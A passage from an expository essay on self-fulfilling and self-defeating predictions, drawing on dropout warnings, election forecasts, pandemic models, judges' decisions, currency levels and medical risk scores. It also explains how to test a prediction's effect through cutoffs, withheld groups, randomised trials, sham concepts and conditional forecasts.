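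We can't tell from these figures alone whether the labels affected anyone. A high-risk label is meant to be self-defeating by getting students the help they need to graduate. But it could be self-fulfilling if it discourages students or lowers their teachers' expectations. Former students described this danger to the news organisation The Markup, and one of them says in its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that labelling children "high risk" amounts to not giving them a chance.

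Perdomo and colleagues measured the net effect with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The system labeled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Students on either side of this cutoff were almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would probably be due to the label.

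| Change of label | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The best estimate is that a high-risk label helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect. An increase of 5 points would be valuable, since that is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Two earlier trials randomly assigned schools in other places to use similar systems. The larger trial covered 73 schools and found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades. The smaller trial's findings were similar.

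The Wisconsin result helps in studying self-fulfilling predictions because it measures accuracy and influence separately. Graduation rates in the moderate-risk and high-risk groups differ by at least 13 points. If the labels had produced most of this gap by discouraging students, graduation should have dropped sharply at the cutoff, but the confidence interval makes a drop of more than 2 points unlikely. The predictions therefore seem to be largely adoption-independent, at least for students near the cutoff. The method provides less evidence about students far below it, or about any effect of the system that didn't depend on the labels.

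The scores also made students' chances of graduating look worse than they were. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Most of that 45-point gap was probably ordinary model error rather than a sign that the warnings got students help, because the gap is far larger than any plausible effect of the label.

The effect may have been small partly because schools had little power to change the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a student's school and district predicted dropout almost as well as the full model. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. A counsellor can arrange tutoring for a student flagged as at risk, but can't change the school's budget or the district's poverty.

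### Published chances of winning an election

A published forecast could change an election by persuading people that their vote won't matter. In a standard model, someone votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of their side winning, D is their sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that one side is almost certain to win lowers the P that voters have in mind.

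Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, first tested how people understand such forecasts. They told 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race, giving some the expected share of the vote and others the chance of winning. People who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a share of 56.5%. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, which was equivalent in this race, expected a much larger share, 64.6%.

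The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Each player belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, so B, the value of winning rather than losing, was $4. Someone who cared only about money should have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 1 in 4. Before deciding, players saw a randomly chosen forecast. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast was 20 points from even odds, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even odds. The forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect.

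A forecast that lowers turnout can still come true. Suppose one candidate has 520 supporters and the other has 480, and a forecast of an easy win for the first keeps 6% of each side at home. The first candidate still wins, by about 489 votes to 451. Even if only the first candidate's supporters stayed home, the result would be about 489 to 480. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the team in the lead reacted differently from the team behind. Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 relies partly on the fact that the audiences of forecasting websites leaned left.

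The statistician Andrew Gelman reviews the dispute over this suggestion in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on whether people said they intended to vote. Westwood and his colleagues replied that stated intentions are a poor guide to turnout, since about 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote, whatever forecast they saw. Urminsky also argued that forecasts are unlikely to change results. In a close race the probability is near 50% and misleads few people, while in a lopsided race many people would have to stay home to change the outcome.

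Urminsky's argument is weaker when the forecast is wrong. In 2016, forecasters gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, but she lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Voters in those states saw forecasts typical of a safe lead, even though a small change in turnout could have decided the result. Gelman concludes that nobody knows whether the forecasts changed the outcome.

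The evidence is firmer that turnout falls when people are nearly certain of the result. Some French overseas territories used to vote after the media had released exit polls from mainland France. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of the reform that ended this, which found that voting after the exit polls had reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. Exit polls are much more conclusive than a forecast published weeks ahead, so forecasts probably reduce turnout by no more than this.

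### Pandemic models

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published a coronavirus report known as Report 9. Its model simulated individual people meeting at home, school, work and elsewhere. One graph showed that, even with the milder measures then being considered, patients would need far more intensive care beds than the UK had.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, trace how the report may have changed the epidemic it described:

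- **Advice.** Early in March, the government's scientific advisers had offered a range of options. On 18 March, two days after first discussing the Imperial model, they recommended closing schools immediately.
- **Policy.** The government abandoned its earlier strategy as soon as the report came out, and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days.
- **Individual behaviour.** News coverage of the projections may have led people to see fewer others, or to follow the rules more strictly.

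The evidence for the first two routes is good, though it is mainly the order of events. Van Basshuysen and colleagues call the third more speculative. People in many places cut their contacts before governments told them to, but they may have been reacting to case numbers.

Because the UK took stronger measures, critics were mistaken when they later compared the death toll with the report's projection for a country without them and called the model too pessimistic. The report's projections for stricter policies make a fairer comparison, but even these are hard to judge because they depend on how much social distancing reduces contact, which the model's own publicity could change. For example, under a rule that lets people meet one person from outside their household, someone could see a different friend every night or the same friend each time, and a frightening graph may persuade people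 to keep to the same friend.

Nobody can infer the size of the report's effect from the death toll, because the epidemic was already getting worse and the government might have acted a few days later anyway. The report's influence may also have done harm. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the belief that the model's predictions were exaggerated may have made the government more reluctant to order a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when its advisers asked for one.

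They suggest crediting a model, after the event, for changing behaviour in a useful way. But they don't want modelers to exaggerate a projection to achieve this. That would be steering, and people would have good reason to distrust the next model.

### Facial features and judges' decisions

The closest case to an AI-taught concept in a human institution comes from the courts of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Judges there decide whether to jail defendants until trial, and by law they should base this on the risk of releasing them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict these decisions from mug shots alone. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent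 and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

To find out which facial features the algorithm was using, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in their predicted chance of detention. They showed 54 people 50 pairs each, asked which defendant the judge would detain, and told them the right answer each time. The guesses started out little better than chance but were 67% accurate after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well-groomed the person was. The researchers then made new pairs that were alike in grooming, and another group noticed that some faces were heavier, meaning wider or rounder.

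Both features also predicted judges' real decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern.

If judges learned about these features, their response would depend on what they thought the features meant. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively regard the influence of faces as an error by judges. A judge who agreed might try to ignore grooming. If half the judges fully succeeded, and their cases were similar to everyone else's, the 5.5-point gap would shrink to about 2.75. Someone who then tested the concept on new cases might think the original finding was a fluke, even though the gap had shrunk because judges believed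 the finding and acted on it.

A judge could also mistake untidiness for a sign of danger and jail more untidy defendants. The concept of untidiness would then predict more accurately who is jailed. The judge would see little evidence of the mistake, because defendants in jail can't show that they would have turned up for trial.

Defence lawyers might respond too, by making sure their clients look tidy in court. If judges react to how people look at the hearing, grooming in the mug shot would then become a worse predictor. Lawyers can't change a narrow face in the same way. Judges may be unable to stop reacting to faces even if they know they do it. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings about bias have little effect on doctors.

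Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which members of the public played the part of judges and saw defendants' faces that had been randomly altered. Participants more often chose to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced, which suggests that appearance can influence such decisions. The experiment didn't vary what participants knew about this pattern, so it can't show how real judges would behave after learning it. Testing that would require telling some judges about the pattern and comparing their later decisions with those of judges who hadn't heard about it.

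### Why the effects differ

| Forecast | Who acts on it | Their power over the outcome | Time until the outcome | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coma patient won't recover | Doctors and families | Can ensure death, but not recovery | Hours or days | Self-fulfilling for some patients |
| A student will drop out | School staff | Limited | Nearly five years | Small, perhaps self-defeating |
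| A candidate will win easily | Voters | Tiny for each voter | Days or weeks | Unknown in real elections |
| Hospitals will run out of beds | Government and public | Considerable | Weeks | Self-defeating if read as a plain prediction |
| A judge will jail an untidy defendant | Judges | Complete | Immediate | Either direction |

A forecast can fulfil itself only to the extent that the people acting on it can change the outcome. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread early results and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues note that betting odds jumped and US government bond yields rose slightly. Traders who saw the forecast could move prices within minutes, but they could not change the votes already cast.

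Whether a forecast helps bring about its outcome or prevent it depends on what people want and whether they think they can get it. A doctor who tells a smoker to expect a heart attack within ten years hopes to be proved wrong, and the patient may quit. A coma patient can't respond to a forecast, and doctors who think recovery is impossible see no reason to keep trying. School staff could give a high-risk student more help if they think the student can still graduate, or spend the time on someone else if they have given up. Sometimes the forecaster has an interest in being right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts what a visitor will like and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

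A forecast that reaches more people doesn't always have a larger effect, because their reactions can cancel out, as when both candidates' supporters stay home. A forecast may have more effect by reaching a few powerful people, as Report 9 did. Nechepurenko concludes from earlier research that political elites respond to published probabilities much more than voters do.

A long delay gives other influences time to outweigh the forecast's effect and slows the model's learning. Wisconsin's model for 2020–21 used data on students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. If schools had found a highly effective way to help eighth-graders in 2020, the model would have kept giving them pessimistic scores for about five years before the first results reached its training data.

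## Tests that withhold or randomise the concept

The cutoff in Wisconsin's dropout warnings let researchers separate the effect of a label from differences between students. Without a cutoff or similar break, an analyst has only the usual records of each case's features, the model's prediction and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that such records are generally not enough to determine how the prediction affected the outcome.

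### When ordinary records are enough

The problem involves the features X of a case, the prediction Ŷ that a model makes from them, and the outcome Y. The features can affect the outcome directly, and they can also affect it through the prediction, because people act on it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for cases with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. The term "do" marks a prediction that somebody imposes, as opposed to one that the model happened to give.

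If the model is a fixed function of the features, banks with the same accounts always get the same flag, so the records contain each kind of bank with only one prediction. A theory in which only the features affect the outcome will fit those records as well as the true theory, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. The effect of the prediction therefore can't be identified without further assumptions. Cejka's plan to remove reflexivity with standard econometrics has this problem whenever everyone follows the same fixed rule.

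Adding the recorded predictions to the analysis doesn't help by itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried it in a simulation that combined real census data with invented reactions to income predictions. The fitted model attributed the outcome entirely to the predictions, even the part that came directly from people's features. When the researchers switched to a different predictor, this model did worse than one that left out the predictions.

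Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which records can reveal the effect of predictions on outcomes. The simplest is when the predictions contain some randomness. If a lender adds noise to its credit scores, for example to protect applicants' privacy, applicants with the same features get different scores, and comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the scores. This works only for predictions that the system that produced the records had some chance of giving. Noise of up to 5 points can't show what a change of 30 points would do. They also note that random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which they don't expect under current lending regulation. Luck can sometimes replace deliberate noise. Two equally able students may get different test scores, and so different predictions, but researchers can use this only if they know how luck affects the scores.

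A model without any randomness can still reveal its effect if it is *overparameterised*, which here means more complicated than the direct relationship between the features and the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts ŷ = 2x + x² and that the outcome is 3x + 0.5ŷ. Substituting the prediction gives

outcome = 4x + 0.5x²

An analyst who knows that x's direct effect on the outcome is linear can attribute the curve to the prediction. Each unit of prediction must then add 0.5 to the outcome, which leaves 3x as the direct effect. But if the prediction did nothing and the direct effect were 4x + 0.5x², the records would be the same. The method therefore depends on knowing the shape of the direct effect. The proof also assumes that the two effects add up and that the prediction's effect is proportional to the prediction's size.

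Discrete outputs help for a similar reason. A label such as "high risk" changes abruptly at a cutoff while the features change smoothly, which made the Wisconsin comparison possible. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, and it measures the label's effect only for people near the cutoff, unless the label affects everyone equally.

All of these methods need a record of the prediction each case received. Suppose every 10 points of predicted risk raise a borrower's actual risk by 5, and a lender switches to a model whose predictions are 20 points higher. An analyst who has only features and outcomes will now underestimate the risk by 10 points, and may conclude that borrowers have changed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this kind of error grows with both the strength of the reaction and the distance between the two models' predictions. They also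 point out that few public datasets include the predictions in use when the data was collected.

### Three worlds to tell apart

Where the records lack useful variation, researchers have to create it or find cases that the concept did not influence. A third version of the banking example shows what such a test has to detect. In world C, the pattern reflects a real weakness, as in world B, but lenders respond to a flag by arranging a rescue, which halves the number of failures.

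| Failure rate | World A (empty pattern) | World B (real weakness) | World C (real weakness and rescue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged banks, lenders don't act | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Flagged banks, lenders act | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Unflagged banks | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After full adoption, an observer sees only the last two rows. Forecasts of 30% for the flagged banks still appear perfectly calibrated in worlds A and B, but in world C they are double the actual failure rate, and the AUC is 0.58 instead of about 0.66. The pattern that caused 25 failures therefore scores better than the one that helped prevent 15. An analyst who retrained the model on data from world C would lower the forecast to 15% and might persuade lenders that rescues were unnecessary.

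### Old records and sealed predictions

The easiest way to fill in the first row is to apply the concept to cases from before anyone knew it, as researchers did with option prices from before 1973. If the pattern picks out banks that failed ten years ago, lenders can't have caused those failures by acting on it. The test assumes that conditions haven't changed since, and that the AI didn't learn the pattern from those same failures. It can't be used for the invented banks because their product is too new.

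Records from before a concept was introduced may also reflect actions based on similar knowledge, because a new concept often overlaps with what decision-makers already partly knew. For example, ASPRE is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that doctors may already have given aspirin to some of the women in the score's original data because they seemed to be at risk. Aspirin lowers that risk, so these early records may understate it.

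Comparing outcomes before and after adoption is weaker than testing the concept on old cases alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may have changed at the same time, or outcomes may have been improving or worsening anyway.

Sealed predictions avoid the problem of changed conditions. A forecaster writes down which banks the pattern flags, deposits the list with a third party, and opens it after the outcomes are known. Grunberg and Modigliani would have called these private forecasts. Nobody can act on them, and the AI can't have memorised outcomes that hadn't happened when the list was made.

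Sealing the names of just 20 flagged banks can help the forecaster tell world A from world B. Four or more failures would happen only about 1.6% of the time in world A, where one is typical, but about 89% of the time in world B. The test can't separate world B from world C, however, because flagged banks fail at 30% in both when nobody acts. In world C, sealing the names also leaves 20 weak banks without a rescue while the forecaster waits.

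The list of flagged banks has to be sealed before lenders are taught the pattern, because lenders who have learned it can find it in a bank's accounts without seeing the list. A sealed list also fails if its owner acts on it, for instance by betting against the shares of the flagged banks.

### A group of cases without the concept

Decision-makers can keep testing a concept while they use it by setting some cases aside. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose doing this for risk scores in medicine. A random group of patients gets no score, and doctors treat them as they would without one. Nobody acts on predictions about these patients, unlike in an ordinary held-out test.

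Tests that withhold or randomise a score are mainly meant to make it safe to retrain. Aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia by about 37%. If doctors give it to the women with the highest ASPRE scores and the developers then retrain on all patients, the new score will underestimate similar women's risk without aspirin. Retraining until the score is performatively stable, meaning that it accurately predicts outcomes under the treatment it leads to, doesn't remove the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at about 30%, which would be accurate but would lead to milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

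A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one. If N is the total number of patients and n the number without a score, the total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n cases. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, counting each case of pre-eclampsia as a cost of one, the best size was about 10,300 by one method and 13,300 by another. Either is around 3% of the total. These figures come partly from synthetic data, because the researchers didn't have ASPRE's original records. Under a common assumption about how accuracy improves with data, a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large.

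Patients who received a high score but no treatment are not a substitute, because their doctors may have had good reasons for not treating them that aren't in the records. The same is true of doctors who ignore a poor prognosis.

In the banking example, suppose a regulator randomly chooses 50 of the 100 flagged banks and keeps their flags from lenders. The table gives the expected number of failures, assuming that lenders don't discover the flags themselves:

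| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged banks, flags withheld | 2.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 flagged banks, flags disclosed | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Effect of acting on the flags | +25 points | 0 | −15 points |

Comparing the withheld banks with the unflagged banks shows whether the pattern predicts failure when nobody acts on it, which it does in worlds B and C but not in world A. Comparing the disclosed banks with the withheld banks shows whether acting on the pattern causes or prevents failures.

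The test shows whether the pattern is real much more reliably than it shows the effect of disclosure. A regulator who called the pattern empty after seven or fewer failures among the withheld banks, and real after eight or more, would be wrong less than 1% of the time in any of the three worlds. But the standard error of the difference between the disclosed and withheld groups is 7 to 9 points, so the 25-point effect in world A would stand out, while the 15-point benefit in world C could easily be mistaken for chance.

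### Random disclosure, staggered adoption and cutoffs

Hiding flags from lenders fails if they have learned to recognise the pattern themselves. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe the same problem with doctors who learn how a score behaves and apply what they learned to patients who don't have one. They suggest assigning some doctors only to patients without scores. Researchers could instead give those patients dummy scores, perhaps drawn from expert opinion, without telling doctors which scores are real. A dummy score won't fool a doctor who can work out the real one from the patient's records.

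When people carry a concept in their heads, it makes more sense to randomise who learns it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which only some care-givers get access to a model. In banking, researchers could teach the pattern to randomly chosen lenders and compare their borrowers' outcomes with those of other lenders' borrowers. This would measure the overall effect of teaching the pattern, including when lenders misunderstand or ignore it.

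The trial tells much more if somebody secretly records which banks the pattern would flag in the group that didn't learn it. Suppose each group of lenders serves 500 banks, 50 of them flagged, and the analyst compares only the overall failure rates:

| Overall failure rate | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders who learned the pattern | 7.5% | 7.5% | 6% |
| Lenders who didn't | 5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

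The effects are now a tenth as large, because nine in ten banks have no flag and fare the same either way. In world A the difference is 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the analyst could easily miss it. Among flagged banks alone, the difference is 25 points. The uncertainty will be larger if lenders differ greatly in other ways, because the trial randomises lenders rather than banks.

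Even if everyone will eventually get the concept, it may still be possible to randomise when they get it. In a *stepped wedge* trial, groups start using a model one after another in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, cite a trial of this kind in Wales, where researchers gave general practices a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions.

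Staggering the adoption of the concept helps separate its effect from other changes. Suppose a recession in world B raises the failure rate of flagged banks from 30% to 40% just as the first lenders adopt the pattern. In a before-and-after comparison, the pattern would appear to have caused the rise, but flagged banks whose lenders are still waiting would also fail at 40%. The order in which lenders adopt the pattern has to be random, because those who volunteer to go first may already have the riskiest borrowers. The waiting period also has to be long enough for outcomes to appear. If banks take a year to fail after losing credit and a new group of lenders starts each month, most of the waiting lenders will have adopted the pattern before its first effects appear.

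A cutoff can provide some of the same evidence without anyone deliberately withholding the concept. Suppose the pattern gives each bank a score from 0 to 100, and lenders act only on scores above 70. In world A, the failure rate would stay at 5% up to the cutoff and then jump. In world B, it would climb steadily with the score, with no jump at 70. In world C, it would climb up to the cutoff and then fall by half. The comparison is unreliable if banks adjust their accounts to stay at 69, or if regulators also start inspections at 70.

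### A sham concept taught the same way

A more direct way to test the effect of belief is to teach people a made-up concept. Randomly chosen lenders could learn an arbitrary pattern while others learn the real one, with equally confident explanations and the same number of flags. If banks flagged by the arbitrary pattern also fail at a rate of 30%, acting on a flag is enough to produce the failures.

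That result would not prove that the real pattern predicts nothing by itself. Losing credit might also endanger any sound bank in world B, and the sham would then produce 30% there too. The sham shows the effect belief can have, but only cases in which nobody acts show what the real concept predicts without that effect. The best design therefore includes both a sham and cases in which nobody acts.

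Some laboratory evidence suggests that sham forecasts can change outcomes. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played 180 rounds of a game in which they inflated a balloon for real money. They saw messages saying that the odds might get worse or better. The odds never systematically changed, but the messages affected how much risk people took and how much they earned.

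Currency markets provide a much larger comparison between real and arbitrary concepts, though it lacks an important part of the sham design. Every morning, trading firms send customers lists of "support" and "resistance" levels. A falling exchange rate is supposed to stop falling at a support level, and a rising one is supposed to stop rising at a resistance level. *Support for Resistance* (Osler, 2000) tested the levels that six firms published between January 1996 and March 1998 for the dollar against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound.

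Osler recorded a hit when a rate came within 0.01% of a level, and a bounce if it was back on the original side of the level 15 minutes later. For comparison, Osler generated 10,000 sets of arbitrary levels from each rate's recent range. Rates bounced off the published levels 60.8% of the time and off the arbitrary ones 56.2% of the time. They bounced off the published levels more often for every firm and currency, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of 16 cases.

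The arbitrary levels existed only in Osler's computer, so no trader acted on them. The two sets of levels therefore differ both in who chose them and in whether anyone saw them:

| Bounce rate | Published | Never published |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that firms chose | 60.8% | Unknown |
| Arbitrary levels | Unknown | 56.2% |

If traders caused the extra bounces by buying at support levels because they had read about them, prices should bounce just as often at arbitrary levels once somebody publishes them. If the firms were skilled at finding turning points, the extra bounces should appear at their levels even when nobody publishes them. The comparison can't separate these explanations without figures for at least one of those cases, and Osler leaves open the possibility of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

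Some other results count mildly against belief as the main cause. Levels on which two or more firms agreed did not reliably do better than levels from a single firm, although more traders presumably saw them. But Osler couldn't weight firms by how many orders their customers placed, so agreement between two minor firms counted as much as agreement between two major ones. Most firms' levels also kept some predictive power five business days after publication. This is only weak evidence that they worked without fresh publicity, because the firms reused about three-quarters of their still-relevant levels from one day to the next.

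The firms' preference for round numbers suggests another explanation for the bounces. About 96% of their levels ended in 0 or 5, compared with 20% expected by chance. In a later paper, *Currency Orders and Exchange-Rate Dynamics*, Osler (2001) examined 9,667 customer orders at a large bank. Many were take-profit orders, which tell a dealer to sell a currency if it rises to a certain price or buy it if it falls to one. These orders push the price back, and they cluster at round numbers. An exchange rate could therefore bounce at 1.6500 even if no firm had published that level.

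This explains how the bounces could happen but not why customers choose those prices. They may like round numbers, or they may have learned that such numbers are support levels. A firm could find out by listing equally round levels, some of its own choosing and some chosen at random, and publishing only a random half of each kind, though its customers might reasonably object.

### Spillovers, leaks and slow results

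All the randomised designs assume that what happens to one case doesn't affect the others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make the same assumption in their proofs, and note that changing one person's prediction may have quite different effects from changing everyone's. Banks lend to each other and share depositors, so if a bank in the disclosed group fails, it could easily bring down one in the withheld group.

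In world A, acting on a flag raises a bank's failure rate by 25 points. If a share s of that effect spills over to the withheld banks, the contrast between the groups shrinks to 25 × (1 − s) points:

| Share that spills over | Withheld banks that fail | Disclosed banks that fail | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| 0.4 | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
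| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |

With complete spillover, the results of world A are identical to those of world B. The flagged banks would seem to have been weak and the lenders to have done no harm, when in fact the lenders had caused the failures in both groups. In world C, rescuing half the flagged banks might calm depositors at the others, and the rescue would then seem less effective than it was. Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect, because lenders who refuse banks whose flags were disclosed may offer some of that money to banks whose flags were withheld.

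Leaks produce much the same numbers as spillovers. If the lenders to 40% of the withheld banks find out about the flags and act on them, the failure rate among all withheld banks in world A will be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. Lending records can help distinguish leaks from spillovers. After a leak, withheld banks should lose credit, while spillovers through frightened depositors can bring down banks whose lenders have kept lending to them.

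Analysts can reduce spillovers by randomising separate regions instead of individual banks. They can also vary the share of flagged banks that lenders know about in each region. If banks whose flags were withheld fail more often where lenders know about 80% of the flags than where they know about 20%, the effects of disclosure are spreading to those banks. But there may be too few sufficiently separate regions for a useful comparison.

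A central bank has only one economy, so it can't withhold an inflation target from half of it. It might randomise over time instead, for example by tossing a coin each quarter to decide whether to publish a forecast. Ten years of this would give only 40 observations, and the effects of each announcement would have to fade before the next toss. Those effects often last longer, because people remember old forecasts and failed banks stay closed. Other countries can serve as a comparison, but nobody assigned their policies at random.

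Rare outcomes cause a similar shortage of evidence. If the failure rates for flagged banks without action were 0.5% and 3% instead of 5% and 30%, a group of 50 withheld banks would have no failures 78% of the time in world A and 22% of the time in world B. The regulator would need about 500 withheld banks to expect as many failures as before. When outcomes are years away, as with eighth-graders who may drop out of high school, the concept may have changed before the results arrive. Signs such as grades come sooner, but an intervention can improve grades without keeping anyone in school.

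### The ethics of withholding a warning

Withholding a useful warning in a test may harm the people who go without it. Chislett and colleagues compare two medical models to show how much the harm depends on the model. SPARRA estimates each Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors can consider it alongside other information. Withholding this estimate is likely to do little immediate harm, so Chislett and colleagues think it may be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for hospital patients who could die within hours of a missed warning. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

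They also compare ways of choosing who goes without. A simple random sample is the most representative, but people in it haven't agreed to take part. Asking for volunteers respects people's choice but tends to produce an unusual group, so a model trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Randomising whole hospitals or districts gives patients in the same place the same care, but care then differs between places.

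Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving everyone the score can be less ethical than withholding it from some patients. Withholding limits the harm to the patients who go without the score, while a score that nobody can safely update becomes less accurate for everyone. In their mathematical model, the harm from retraining on treated patients grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a withheld group of the right size and frequent enough updates, the harm grows only as N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large suffers about four times as much. Chislett and colleagues accept much of this argument but don't think it settles the matter, because having no score is often most dangerous in the settings where an inaccurate one would do the most damage.

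Both papers assume that the score helps. Doctors usually justify randomised trials by *equipoise*, real uncertainty about which option is better, and Chislett and colleagues think a risk score can meet that standard only when it is first introduced. A concept newly learned from an AI is at that stage. In world A, about 12 fewer banks would fail among the 50 whose flags the regulator withholds than among the disclosed banks, while in world C about 7 more would fail. Until somebody runs the test, nobody knows which group would do better, so an early trial is easier to justify than a late one. A sham concept is harder to defend, because in world A every arbitrary flag would put a sound bank in danger.

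### When everyone has adopted the concept

Suppose nobody ran such a test, and all lenders now cut off every flagged bank and no others. Let q(x, a) be a bank's chance of failure, where x is 1 if the bank shows the pattern and a is 1 if lenders cut it off. Since a always equals x, we can learn only q(0, 0), which is 5%, and q(1, 1), which is 30%, from the records. Worlds A and B differ in q(1, 0), the failure rate of flagged banks that keep their credit, which we can't learn from the records because there are no such banks.

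Every flagged bank has a 30% chance of failure in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many of them fail. Every value of q(1, 0) between 0 and 100% fits the data equally well, and a better algorithm or a longer history can't change that. Retraining can't change it either, because the 30% forecast is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable in both worlds.

Other evidence might still help. An inspector could examine the failed banks' books to see whether their loans went bad before or after they lost credit. Some flagged banks might also have kept their credit by accident, because their lenders had never heard of the pattern. But nobody can count on such accidents, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise planning how to update a score before anyone starts using it. This advice is even more important for a concept that people have to learn, because a regulator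 can stop sending out flags, but lenders who know the pattern will still recognise it.

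## Predictions conditional on what people do

Once everyone has learned a concept, nobody can withhold it, but its teacher can still restate it as a *conditional prediction*, which gives the expected outcome for each action people might take. In world A of the banking example, a flagged bank has a 5% chance of failure if lenders keep lending and a 30% chance if they stop. In world B, the chance is 30% either way. After lenders have cut off every flagged bank, a plain forecast of 30% is right in both worlds, but the conditional predictions still differ. In world A, an unflagged bank would have the same conditional predictions as a flagged one, so anyone who compared the two banks would see that the pattern adds nothing to these predictions.

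A conditional prediction can be right even when no single forecast can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows this with a simple model of Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Infections are always low with distancing and always high without it. No single forecast can then come true, as in the earlier example of a government that prevents crises.

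Suppose the forecaster instead predicts many infections without distancing and few with it. Policymakers choose distancing, infections stay low, and the prediction is correct. Their reaction determines which half of the prediction applies, but it doesn't make either half false. Climate scientists similarly predict global temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant*, given an action, if

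P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Y is the outcome, A is the action and F is the forecast issued. The equation means that once we know which action people took, the forecast makes no further difference to the chance of each outcome.

### What the conditions have to cover

The paper's first theorem concerns a forecaster who knows which things influence which, but not how strongly or in what direction. A correct conditional prediction is then guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. If the forecast also affects the outcome in some other way, the same pattern of influences allows cases in which the outcome differs from whatever is predicted. A correct prediction may still exist in other cases.

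A hidden factor that affects both people's actions and the outcome can make a conditional prediction unreliable, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through those actions. Suppose half of the flagged banks are weak and have a 55% chance of failure, while the other half are sound and have a 5% chance, whatever lenders do. Lenders' inspectors can tell which banks are weak, but the forecaster can't. After a mild forecast, lenders lend to all of the banks, and 30% of those with credit fail. After a grim forecast, they lend only to the sound banks, and 5% of those with credit fail. The failure rate "if lenders keep lending" therefore depends on the forecast, which changes which banks get loans. If the inspectors share their results, the forecaster can make separate predictions for weak and sound banks. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to predictions that use such observed features.

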